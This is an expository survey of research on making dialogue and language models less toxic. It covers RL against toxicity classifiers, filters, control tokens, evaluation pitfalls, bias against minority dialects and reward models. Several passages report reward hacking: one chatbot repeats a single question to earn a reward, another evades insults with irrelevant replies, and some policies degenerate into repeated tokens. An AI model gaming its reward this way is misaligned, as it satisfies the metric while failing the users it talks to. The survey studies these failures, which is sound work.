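In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often Reddit users agree with offensive comments when they reply to them. Crowd-workers labelled 2,000 Reddit threads, marking which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with the comments before it. Users agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they answered, but only 13% of the harmless ones. The researchers suspect that users who disagree with an offensive comment tend not to reply.

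After training on 147 million Reddit threads, DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2, was almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one. So was GPT-3. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads that contained offensive phrases, which reduced the swearing. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies. The offensive replies that remained were harder to detect. The best classifier in the study had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.71 on all comments but only 0.49 on DialoGPT's replies.

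Users may also try to provoke the chatbot. Xu and colleagues paid crowd-workers to do this in 5,784 conversations with various chatbots. The bots replied offensively to about a third of the offensive messages and to 13% of the harmless ones.

### Self-play with a toxicity penalty

Saleh and colleagues trained the chatbot in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* by having it talk to a frozen copy of itself, and they believed their work was the first of its kind. Each conversation began with a sentence from the training data, and each side then spoke only three times because longer conversations tended to wander off topic. The penalty for each reply was the probability that it was toxic, as estimated by a simple classifier that combined naive Bayes with logistic regression and was trained on 160,000 comments from Jigsaw's 2018 competition. Classifiers of this type usually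 rely on word counts, so they share the weaknesses of the bag-of-words model.

In conversation a reply also affects what comes after it. Saleh and colleagues therefore trained each reply on its own reward plus the discounted rewards of later replies:

R = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Suppose the bot's three replies have toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, and γ is 0.5. The total for the first reply is −(0.05 + 0.05 + 0.20) = −0.30. Most of this penalty comes from the insult two turns later, although the first reply was harmless. The added penalty is useful if the first reply started a quarrel, but otherwise it adds noise.

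The simplest way to use this total is REINFORCE, which changes the probability of each word in the reply. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, it is hard to work out which word choices led to a good conversation. Saleh and colleagues added a second level. Their chatbot, a recurrent network trained on 109,000 Reddit conversations, first draws a vector z from a normal distribution. The vector represents the reply as a whole, and a second network turns it into words. Training adjusts both steps:

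loss = −( a R ln p(z | conversation) + b R ln p(words | z, conversation) ),

where a and b set the strength of training at each level. For toxicity and sentiment, the second level made no difference to the score that training reached. It did help with repetition and with staying close to what the other speaker had said. The researchers' explanation is that toxicity depends mostly on the choice of words, while repetition concerns whole replies.

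The toxicity result was checked by counting swear words in the replies to 10,000 test messages. The original chatbot swore in 150 replies (1.5%), and the chatbot trained against the toxicity score swore in fewer than 50. The count doesn't depend on the classifier, but it measures nearly the same thing as a classifier trained on comments labelled for obscenity. It would miss a reply that agrees with a bigoted message without swearing.

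### The chatbot that kept asking one question

Saleh and colleagues trained separate bots on five rewards and asked crowd-workers to chat with them. Users rated quality, fluency, diversity and relevance to what they had said, each from 1 to 7. These are the sums of the four ratings:

| Reward | Word level only | Word and utterance levels |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | 11.2 | 15.5 |
| Little repetition | 13.3 | 14.6 |
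| Low toxicity | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| Positive sentiment | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| Similarity to the user's message | 13.5 | 12.3 |

The paper's printed totals are 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sums of its columns. With the printed totals, the order within each column of the table is the same, but the word-level sentiment bot ranks slightly ahead of the two-level one.

A bot earned the question reward if its reply contained a question word and a question mark. The word-level bot learned to repeat a single question, which earned the full reward every time. It scored higher on this reward than the two-level bot, but users gave it the lowest ratings of all ten bots, including 2.45 for diversity against 4.47 for the two-level bot. Users also had the longest conversations with it. The researchers treat conversation length as a sign of engagement, but by that measure the lowest-rated bot would have ranked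 first.

The paper describes toxicity as a reward that is harder to exploit, and the ratings give this some support. The word-level toxicity bot scored 4.06 for diversity and 4.12 for fluency, so it had not collapsed onto one sentence or started writing gibberish, even though the published loss includes no penalty for drifting from the original model.

The likely reason is that there was little to gain. Saleh and colleagues standardised every reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If 98.5% of replies have a toxicity score of 0.01 and the rest 0.90, a harmless reply gets a standardised reward of +0.12 and a toxic one −8.1. If a fifth of replies contain a question, those replies get +2.0 and the others −0.5. The question reward thus pushes the bot strongly towards asking questions, while the toxicity reward pushes it away from a few bad replies and scores the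 rest almost equally.

But the toxicity reward does not discourage a bot from evading the user. In a sample conversation, a user calls the toxicity-trained bot an idiot, and it answers "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a big deal to me." The sentiment-trained bot answers a hello with nearly the same sentence. Such a reply is irrelevant, but it avoids the toxicity penalty as well as a thoughtful one would. The claim is therefore true only in the sense that the toxicity-trained bot had less incentive to exploit its reward. Self-play gave it little practice with abuse in any case, since its partner was a copy of a chatbot that rarely swore.

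Saleh and colleagues also trained on all five rewards together, which they expected to be harder to exploit. On a scale from 4 to 28, the two-level bot scored a total of 14.5, the original chatbot 14.3 and the word-level bot 13.8. The paper gives no margins of error, and the 0.2-point difference between the top two is tiny. Toxicity had a weight of only 0.05 in the combined reward, against 0.5 for repetition, so this experiment provides very little evidence about training against toxicity.

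### Learning from logged conversations

Several of the same researchers also tried to learn from real users. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online and logged 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. A later version, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used about 45,000 pairs. The researchers computed rewards from the logs and trained new bots without letting them talk to anyone. They could therefore test a bot before exposing it to the public and devise new rewards after the conversations had taken place.

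The method was Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of every possible next word. Its estimate for one word depends on the highest estimate for the word after it, which causes errors when the network learns from a fixed log. Suppose five possible next words are all worth 1.0, but the network estimates them at 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The highest estimate is 0.3 too high, and that error becomes part of the estimate for the previous word. If the bot were talking to people, it would use the overrated word and its estimate would fall toward 1.0. Training on a fixed log doesn't provide this correction, so the bot comes to favor the words it has the least data on.

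One remedy was to compute each estimate five times with different parts of the network switched off and use the lowest. A KL penalty worked better. It was applied word by word, with a β of 2 and the original chatbot as the reference model. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question in every message and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" In the later version, users rated the bots on five scales, for a possible total of 5 to 35. The best penalised bot scored 12.2, and the bot without a penalty scored 8.7.

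The researchers then compared rewards. Sentiment came from DeepMoji, a classifier trained to predict the emojis in tweets, and they applied it to the user's next message or to the bot's own reply. Users could also vote individual replies up or down. These are the totals for bots trained with a KL penalty on a single reward:

| Reward | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| User's votes | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| Sentiment of the user's next message | 15.4 | 14.4 |
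| Sentiment of the bot's own reply | – | 12.1 |
| Bot asks questions | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| Little repetition by the bot | – | 15.5 |
| *No reinforcement learning* | 18.6 | 16.0 |

Each total has a margin of error of about two points. Both papers conclude that signals such as sentiment work better than votes, because users vote too rarely. The 2019 result narrowly supports this, but the 2020 result does not, since the bot trained on votes came third out of eight, level with the one trained on the user's sentiment.

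The closest equivalent of a toxicity reward is a reward for the sentiment of the bot's own replies, because in both cases a classifier scores text that the bot controls completely. A bot can always sound cheerful, but it can't directly control the user's sentiment. The bot trained to improve the sentiment of its own replies had the lowest rating of the eight bots and scored 1.9 out of 7 for diversity.

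None of these bots learned from a toxicity score. In 2020, the researchers included a score from Saleh and colleagues' toxicity classifier among 30 candidate rewards. They kept the eight that best distinguished up-voted replies from down-voted ones, and toxicity was not among them. One likely reason is that the researchers had already removed profanity from the logs.

The most discouraging result is in the last row of the table, where users preferred the original chatbot to every trained bot. The 2019 paper has no rating for the original chatbot; this one comes from an appendix to the 2020 paper, which reprints the 2019 results. The 2020 paper attributes the preference mainly to repetition. With so little data, the trained bots had probably settled on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the log.

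### Filters and canned replies

Xu and colleagues used safety classifiers without reinforcement learning. Their simplest method left BlenderBot's weights unchanged. A classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply, and if it flagged either as unsafe, the bot changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, such as paddleboarding.

One version of the classifier, trained on conversations in which crowd-workers had provoked chatbots, had an F1 score of 0.81 on held-out conversations of this kind, compared with 0.61 for a classifier trained only on older data. A version that read only the latest message reached 0.78, so the examples of people trying to provoke a bot improved the score much more than the earlier turns did.

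For the main safety test, the bots replied to 180 such conversations, and three people judged each reply. In a separate test of engagement, raters compared friendly conversations with each bot and said which one they would rather talk to:

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies to provocation | Preferred to the original | Changes of subject in friendly chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | – | – |
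| Standard safety filter | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Filter trained on provocation | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Filter for sensitive topics only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Trained to change the subject | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Trained to give one canned apology | – | 40% | – |

Only the 37% and 40% figures differ significantly from an even split, so the best filter made the bot much safer with no measurable drawback. But the friendly conversations hardly tested for drawbacks, because that filter intervened in only 0.3% of replies. Someone who wants to discuss a bereavement or a political argument may find an abrupt change of subject much more irritating than someone making friendly conversation would.

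Anyone who downloads the bot can also remove its filter, so Xu and colleagues tried to train the same behaviour into the weights. Wherever the classifier flagged a training example, they replaced the original reply with a change of subject, and they fine-tuned BlenderBot on the result. The bot then needed no classifier during use. On Reddit conversations, the share of its replies that a classifier flagged fell from 10.0% to 0.9%.

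Most of that improvement came from the bot changing the subject instead of answering. It did this in 66% of its replies to Reddit users, although Xu and colleagues' filter had flagged only about 30% of the Reddit training data. In friendly conversations it changed the subject in only 0.2% of replies, so its engagement rating hardly fell. When people tried to provoke it, only 75.6% of its replies were acceptable, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier was used as a filter.

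Deleting the flagged examples was less effective still. In models with 400 million parameters, it reduced flagged replies on Reddit from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing all posts by users who were often offensive discarded 70% of the data but reduced flagged replies only to 11.1%, because many people who are usually polite are sometimes rude. Neither kind of filtering reduced the overlap between the bots' replies and human ones. However, Xu and colleagues argue that a bot trained without examples of abuse does not learn how to answer it and may copy it.

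### Safety tokens

Instead of deleting the flagged examples, Xu and colleagues could also keep them for conditional training, with "safe" and "unsafe" as the tokens. With 400 million parameters and no fine-tuning on friendlier conversations, the results on Reddit were:

| Token | Replies flagged by a classifier |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Safe | 6.1% |
| Unsafe | 74.4% |
| Calm | 3.8% |
| Hostile | 81.4% |

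The last two come from a set of 215 conversational styles. A calm style lowered the score more than the "safe" token did, but human judges found no benefit under provocation, accepting 60% of the calm bot's replies and 62% of those from the same kind of bot without a style. Fine-tuning the full-sized BlenderBot with the "safe" token reduced flagged replies only from 10.0% to 8.0%.

A label of this sort also doesn't show whether a reply agrees with an offensive comment. Baheti and colleagues used their classifiers to label Reddit replies as safe or offensive, and as agreeing or neutral. They then fine-tuned DialoGPT on about 250,000 of the more confidently labelled threads. When they used only the "safe" token, a classifier found as many offensive replies as before, 29.6%, and agreement with offensive comments rose from 14% to 22%. Fine-tuning on safe replies alone (DAPT) reduced offensive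 replies to 16%, but agreement still rose to 18%. Such training apparently encourages polite agreement.

The researchers therefore selected for neutral replies as well as safe ones. Two people rated the results on 250 offensive threads, and a third settled their disagreements:

| Model | Offensive | Agrees with the offensive comment | Plausible as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 65.2% |
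| With "safe" and "neutral" tokens | 22.8% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Fine-tuned on safe, neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% | 77.2% |
| BlenderBot | 13.6% | 26.0% | 91.2% |

Fine-tuning on selected replies again worked better than control tokens, as it had for Gehman and colleagues. With 250 threads, the drop in offensive replies was about as large as the margin of error, and the drop in agreement with offensive comments was smaller than that margin. Plausibility improved, so there was no sign that quality suffered. BlenderBot was the least offensive model but also the most likely to agree, so a ranking by toxicity score alone would not have shown its main fault.

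### Steering the reply as the model writes it

A classifier can also choose among several candidate replies. Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model from 2022, discards candidates whose predicted safety is too low and picks the best of the rest. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) point out in *DIRECTOR* that this requires at least one good candidate. They tested the approach on a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, using toxic Wikipedia comments as prompts. An independent classifier rated 61% of the original replies as safe, and choosing among candidates raised the share only to 75%. With five unrelated candidates and the same risk for every prompt, fewer than 1% of prompts would have had no safe candidate. The candidates were probably too similar, or the classifier used to choose among them rated safety differently from the independent one.

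Another option is unlikelihood training on bad replies, though this also penalises their harmless words. *The CRINGE Loss* (2022) makes the penalty more selective. For each token of a bad reply, the program draws an alternative from the model's likely choices and trains the model to score it above the original token. The model then writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and training repeats. In one printed conversation, the bot plays a prisoner and the user asks about an earlier offence. The model trained by unlikelihood swears and tells of a beating from its father, while the ordinary model talks about buying gum.

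Arora and colleagues' own method, Director, builds the classifier into the language model. The two share most of their layers, but the network has two outputs for every possible next token, its ordinary probability and the probability that the text would still be safe with that token added. The program multiplies them:

P(token) ∝ P_LM(token) × P_safe(token)^w,

where w sets the classifier's influence. In the toy model from the first section, "stranger", "mystery" and "idiot" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If their safety values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 and w is 1, the new probabilities are 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01. One pass through the network gives both numbers for the whole vocabulary. FUDGE, an older method, runs a separate classifier on each of the likeliest tokens and took 2.0 seconds per reply, compared with 0.3 for Director and 0.2 for the original model.

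Director raised the share of safe replies to 90%. It scores the safety of every possible next token, but each training text shows only the token that was used, so most of the scores get no direct training. When Arora and colleagues pulled these untrained scores towards 0.5, the share of safe replies rose to 93%. Word overlap with human replies in friendly conversations stayed at 0.16, but the researchers did not ask people whether the bot had become less interesting to talk to.

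Human judges confirmed the improvement but were stricter than the classifier. They considered 107 of 150 replies from Director safe (71%), compared with 54 from the original model (36%). They preferred Director's reply in 67 cases and the original's in 17, and called the other 66 a tie.

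## Checking whether the trained model is less toxic and still usable

Training a model against a toxicity classifier nearly always lowers the score that classifier gives the model's text. To find out whether readers would also consider the text less toxic, researchers need a judge that was not used in training. They also need to test fluency, variety and the treatment of different groups of people separately, because a toxicity score measures none of them.

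### Scoring with a second classifier

Lu and colleagues tested Quark with Perspective, which had also supplied the reward. Korbak and colleagues tested their pretrained models with Detoxify, the classifier that had labelled the training data. In both cases the models wrote new text for the test, so the low scores show that training changed what they write in general, but not that the classifier scored the new text correctly. If the classifier fails to detect some kind of insult, a model that writes such insults gets a high reward in training and a good result in the test.

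Suppose 20 of every 1,000 texts are still toxic after training, and the classifier used in training misses all 20, so the toxicity rate it measures is zero. A second classifier that catches 90% of toxic texts, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would flag 18 of the 20. But if both classifiers were trained on similar comments, they probably miss similar texts, and the second might flag only 8.

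Faal and colleagues took their reward from a BERT classifier and their test scores from Perspective, both trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. The large drop in Perspective's toxicity scores shows that the policy had not merely exploited a quirk of one BERT model. But the drop doesn't rule out mistakes that both classifiers share, such as missing implicit hatred or rating the word "gay" as too toxic.

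Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and describe the same problem across the field. Researchers used Perspective to filter training data and label examples, then to grade the resulting models, so models that had inherited its errors scored well because of them. Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on their reading of the literature and did not measure how much the errors grew.

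The length of the test samples also affects measured toxicity. Most of the toxicity experiments cut continuations off after 20 tokens, which can leave a fragment such as "ass" at the end of a harmless text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind extended the limit to 100 tokens and deleted any unfinished final sentence. This lowered the toxicity probability of their most heavily filtered model on non-toxic prompts from 0.17 to 0.04. Since a model has more chances to write something toxic in a longer text, much of the original 0.17 probably came from cut-off words and missing context.

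### Human ratings after strong detoxification

Welbl and colleagues also ran the most informative human check. They started with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and made it less toxic in three ways, separately and in combination:

- They trained it on web text from which they had removed documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents.
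- They let the model write up to four continuations and used a BERT classifier to choose a harmless one.
- They steered it with PPLM.

Combining the three methods reduced toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01. They rely on the same kinds of classifier as the reward experiments, though none of them is reinforcement learning.

For each version of the model, Welbl and colleagues selected 300 continuations and had at least three people rate each one. The raters judged whether the continuation added to any toxicity in the prompt, choosing from "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" and "not sure". A random sample would have contained almost nothing toxic, so the researchers drew 30% of the sample from continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity when scored together with their prompts, and corrected for this when they calculated averages. The scarcity of toxic text in random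 samples is also why most of the comparisons between Quark and its rivals ended in ties.

On average, human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, raters judged most texts that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Many of these false alarms mentioned minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's texts that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% of such texts from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

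After detoxification, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the classifier is no worse than before. Suppose it flags 500 of a model's texts, of which 400 are toxic and 100 harmless. Detoxification removes 95% of the toxic ones but only 60% of the harmless ones, leaving 20 toxic and 40 harmless. The share of flagged texts that are toxic falls from 80% to 33%. Further training could then halve the number of flagged texts without removing any toxic ones.

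Welbl and colleagues also calculated how well each classifier's scores ranked the texts compared with the human ratings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation:

| Version of the model | BERT classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Training data filtered by Perspective at 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Output filtered by BERT | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 0.43 | 0.17 |
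| PPLM | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The second row is consistent with the idea that using a classifier to select training data makes it a less reliable measure of toxicity. Perspective's agreement with people fell considerably, while BERT's hardly changed. The third row doesn't fit this explanation, because BERT was used to select the output but Perspective's agreement fell. With 300 texts per version, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1, so chance may explain some of the pattern. The table is a good reason to use more than one classifier, but it doesn't establish that the one used in training always becomes the less reliable of the two.

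This study is less informative about toxic text that gets a low score, which is the error that reinforcement learning rewards. Only 105 of the 300 texts per version came from the lowest quarter of the scale, where nearly all of a detoxified model's output lies. Even if raters found none of the 105 toxic, the true rate could be almost 3%, about twenty times the rate that Perspective's scores imply for Quark. A researcher looking for exploitation of the classifier would need people to rate many more low-scoring texts.

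Human ratings are also imprecise. The raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, about as much as raters did on the Wikipedia comments with which this field began. Their instructions did not specify whether sarcasm, neutral reports of crimes or quotations of toxic speech counted as toxic. The work is also unpleasant, and 62% of the raters said in a survey that it had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

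### Fluency and variety

Lu and colleagues measured fluency as perplexity under GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities. They measured variety by counting the different pairs of adjacent tokens in a text and dividing by the number of tokens. A 20-token text contains 19 pairs, so it scores 0.95 if no pair repeats.

Text can have low perplexity and still be unreadable. For comparison with their main run, Faal and colleagues trained one policy without the KL penalty. It continued the sentence about two Asian girls with "success, the government said today" and then repeated the fragment "cour" until the end. Its continuations of other prompts ended in "prec prec prec" or "Recomm Recomm Recomm". So a toxicity reward without a KL penalty can produce degenerate text, as the sentiment reward did for Ziegler and colleagues.

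Here is the calculation for a text of that kind, with invented probabilities. It has six ordinary tokens followed by "cour" 14 times:

| Tokens | Probability of each | Sum of negative logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary tokens | 0.09 | 14.4 |
| First "cour" | 0.00001 | 11.5 |
| Second "cour" | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| Third "cour" | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Eleven more | 0.95 | 0.6 |

The negative log probabilities total 31.1 and average 1.56, so the perplexity is e^1.56, or about 4.7. An ordinary sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.09 each has a perplexity of 11.1. The repetitive text scores more than twice as well because, after a few repetitions, the model gives the next "cour" a high probability. The repetition does show up in the count of distinct pairs, which is only seven, for a score of 0.35.

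Several studies found that perplexity is an unreliable measure of text quality. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) showed that repeated passages lower perplexity, that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, and that punctuation can change it considerably. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), putting a long string of nonsense words in front of a short Chinese sentence reduced its perplexity from 17.2 to 5.9. Even with a stronger model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that perplexity did not match the coherence of the text.

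The lowest perplexity is not necessarily the best. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports a perplexity of 12.4 for human-written text and argues that generated text should come close to that figure. *Mirostat* (Basu et al., 2020) links very low perplexity to repetition and very high perplexity to incoherence.

Distinct pairs have the opposite weakness. Random words get an excellent score, though their perplexity would be high. A policy that answers every prompt with the same well-formed sentence does well on both measures, since the sentence is fluent and has no internal repetition. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, for example, a slogan about supporting journalism filled 44% of the PPO samples. Detecting this problem requires comparing samples with each other. Korbak and colleagues pooled 2,048 samples and calculated the entropy of their vocabulary, and they also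 measured how many word sequences the samples had in common.

Some researchers also calculate perplexity the other way round, by testing how well the trained model predicts text that people wrote. This measures how well the model has learned language, which is different from the quality of its output. In Lu and colleagues' experiment on repetition, an ordinarily fine-tuned GPT-2 had a perplexity of 24.2 on Wikipedia text, while the model trained with both Quark and unlikelihood scored worse, at 28.0. But people rated the second model's text 3.87 overall and the first model's only 1.96.

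Short samples can read well even when detoxification has damaged a model's other abilities. Welbl and colleagues' raters found the detoxified models' texts about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the original model's, with differences of four percentage points at most. But the model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted web text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A researcher who wants to use the model for more than short continuations therefore has to test its abilities separately.

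### Whose language the model loses

An average over all text can also hide a loss that falls mainly on some groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021; a different Xu from the BlenderBot experiments) tested this on a medium-sized GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They detoxified the model in four ways: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and a filter that chose the least toxic of ten outputs. Then they measured how well the first three versions predicted harmless tweets. Some tweets mentioned minority groups, and others came in pairs with equivalent content, one in African-American English and one in White-aligned English.

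With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. The original GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African-American English that it had on the White-aligned equivalents, and under strong steering with GeDi the ratio approached 400. Some of the general rise in perplexity comes from testing on tweets, since the classifiers and fine-tuned models had learned from comments on news sites. That can't easily explain why the gap between the dialects grew as detoxification got stronger.

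Crowd-workers compared continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's own, for 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models did worse on prompts in African-American English, especially at staying on topic. Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample for comparing four methods, but the result agrees with the perplexities.

Welbl and colleagues found the same tendency with filtered training data. They report the *loss*, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity:

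| Human-written text | Loss before filtering | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia on male actors | 3.412 | smaller increase |
| Wikipedia on female actors | 3.414 | larger increase |
| Wikipedia on European Americans | 3.68 | smallest increase of four ethnic groups |
| Wikipedia on Hispanic Americans | 3.46 | largest increase of four ethnic groups |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 4.77 | smaller increase |
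| Tweets in African-American English | 5.53 | larger increase |

The original model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group, but filtering harmed its predictions of that text most. Detoxification therefore created a new disadvantage for text about this group, whereas for the dialects it enlarged an existing one.

Perspective gave 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in White-aligned English. Xu and colleagues give two reasons why classifiers score the dialects differently: crowd-workers who don't know African-American English mistake it for rudeness, and many of the toxic comments in the data are attacks on minorities. Hartmann and colleagues say that nobody outside Jigsaw can tell which cause matters more for Perspective, because the company has not documented who labelled its data or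 with what instructions.

The bias also distorts the test of the finished model. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the filtered model's toxicity probability, as scored by Perspective, was 0.22 after African-American English and 0.14 after White-aligned English. Human raters gave its continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

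Faal and colleagues designed their multitask classifier to prevent such harm. The trained policy's low toxicity for every group in BOLD is encouraging, but it does not show whether the classifier prevented the harm. They measured the toxicity and perplexity of the policy's own continuations, while Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues measured how well a model predicts what people write. Faal and colleagues also did not count how often the policy still mentioned the people in the prompt, so it may have equalised the scores by avoiding mention of them.

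The design also has no obvious way to protect a dialect, because its extra labels record whom a comment mentions, not the writer's dialect. None of the reward experiments described here tested the policy on African-American English, so they don't show whether the design helped.

Even the loss can fail to reveal severe bias. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by more than −(ln ε)/n. Suppose a filter accepts a text that mentions women only once in 100 million times. On a text of 100 tokens about a woman, the loss rises by at most 18.4/100, or 0.18 per token. That looks minor, but the system has practically stopped writing about women. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore poor evidence of fairness, even though a large gap is good evidence of harm. A simple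 additional check is to count how often each group appears in the output.

### When the classifier changes or disappears

Toxicity scores from different times are comparable only if the classifier stays the same, but Perspective changed. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old texts in 2023 to measure the effect. RealToxicityPrompts originally had 25,000 sentences in each quarter of the toxicity scale, but only 5,228 remained in the top quarter after rescoring.

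They then rescored the toxicity section of HELM, a public Stanford benchmark that ranked 37 language models and was less than six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its texts were the same and its share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models kept roughly their positions, so the classifier updates mainly reordered models with similar scores, and the differences between detoxification methods are often that small.

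Updates to Perspective did not lower all scores equally. The 2022 paper that introduced UDDIA, a detoxification method, copied its baseline scores from an older paper. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything with the same version of Perspective, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods than before, and DAPT looked better. Adjusting old scores by a fixed amount for their date would therefore not correct old tables.

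Researchers make a subtler error when they rescore the continuations but keep the prompts' old labels. Prompts that no longer count as toxic then stay in the toxic group and make it milder on average, so the model seems safer than it would on prompts that count as toxic under the classifier's new version. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' texts with the date of scoring, and that anyone comparing methods rescore all the texts together.

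That remedy will no longer be available for Perspective after 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw ends the service. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another one. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that benchmarks based on Perspective will then be irreproducible, because nobody will be able to recover or verify a score. They have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers of new classifiers can compare their results with these scores, but the archive can't be used to score the output of a newly trained model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using it only for historical comparison, and otherwise relying on human labels where possible or on calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. They also ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and annotation guidelines.

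Korbak and colleagues' pretraining runs can still be repeated after the closure because Detoxify is a file that anyone can keep. Faal and colleagues' training can also be repeated in principle, but their test can't. For Quark, both the reward and the test will be gone, but Lu and colleagues released the trained model, so other researchers can still generate text with it and have people judge the result.

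## Fixed classifiers compared with reward models learned from human choices

People can also judge a model's text before training ends. In preference training, they choose between texts, and a reward model trained to predict their choices supplies the reward.

### Fitting a reward model

A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model with a new output layer that produces one number for a whole text. For choices between two texts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the loss

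loss = −ln σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),

where r(x, y) is the score of text y after prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability.

Suppose the prompt is "The new referee" and a person chooses between A, "thanked both teams", and B, "is useless". An untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, so it gives A a probability of σ(0.2 − 0.5) = 0.43 of being chosen. The person chooses A, so the loss is −ln 0.43, or about 0.85. The gradient of this loss pushes A's score up and B's down with a strength of 0.57, the probability the model gave to B. Once the scores are 1.1 and −0.4, the probability of A is 0.82, the loss is 0.20 and the strength of the push is 0.18.

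Adding 10 to a reward model's scores for both responses in a comparison would leave the training loss unchanged. A single reward score therefore can't be interpreted by itself, whereas a toxicity score of 0.7 represents a share of readers or a probability. Researchers usually set the zero point after training. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that summaries written by people averaged 0.

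Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four texts at a time and used the four-way version, in which the probability of choosing a text is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. (The loss printed in their paper lacks the minus sign.) They had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but even careful labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and ratings drifted as the policy's writing changed.

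### Who judged which texts

Jigsaw's crowd-workers rated comments that people had posted on websites, and their ratings were for anyone who might later need a toxicity classifier. For a single experiment, Ziegler and colleagues had labellers judge GPT-2's continuations, following the researchers' written instructions and examples. The labellers often disagreed about sentiment, with two of them picking the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%, and two of the researchers agreed with each other about 62% of the time.

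Researchers can also collect new labels for a reward model as the policy changes. In the runs with continuous labelling, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times. Researchers could also retrain a toxicity classifier on human-labelled output from the policy, but those who used toxicity as a reward did not.

### What the 77% shows

Ziegler and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training one policy against a reward model fitted to 5,000 human choices of the most "positive and happy" continuation, and another against the review-sentiment classifier from their gibberish experiment. Both policies continued 1,024 excerpts from books. A majority of three labellers preferred the continuation from the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time.

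The policy trained on human choices beat the original GPT-2 88% of the time and the policy trained with the classifier 77% of the time. These rates correspond to log-odds of 1.99 and 1.21. If the comparisons follow the same formula as the reward model, the log-odds can be subtracted, and the difference of 0.78 implies that the classifier's policy would have beaten the original GPT-2 about 69% of the time. Training with the classifier therefore probably helped, but far less than training on human choices.

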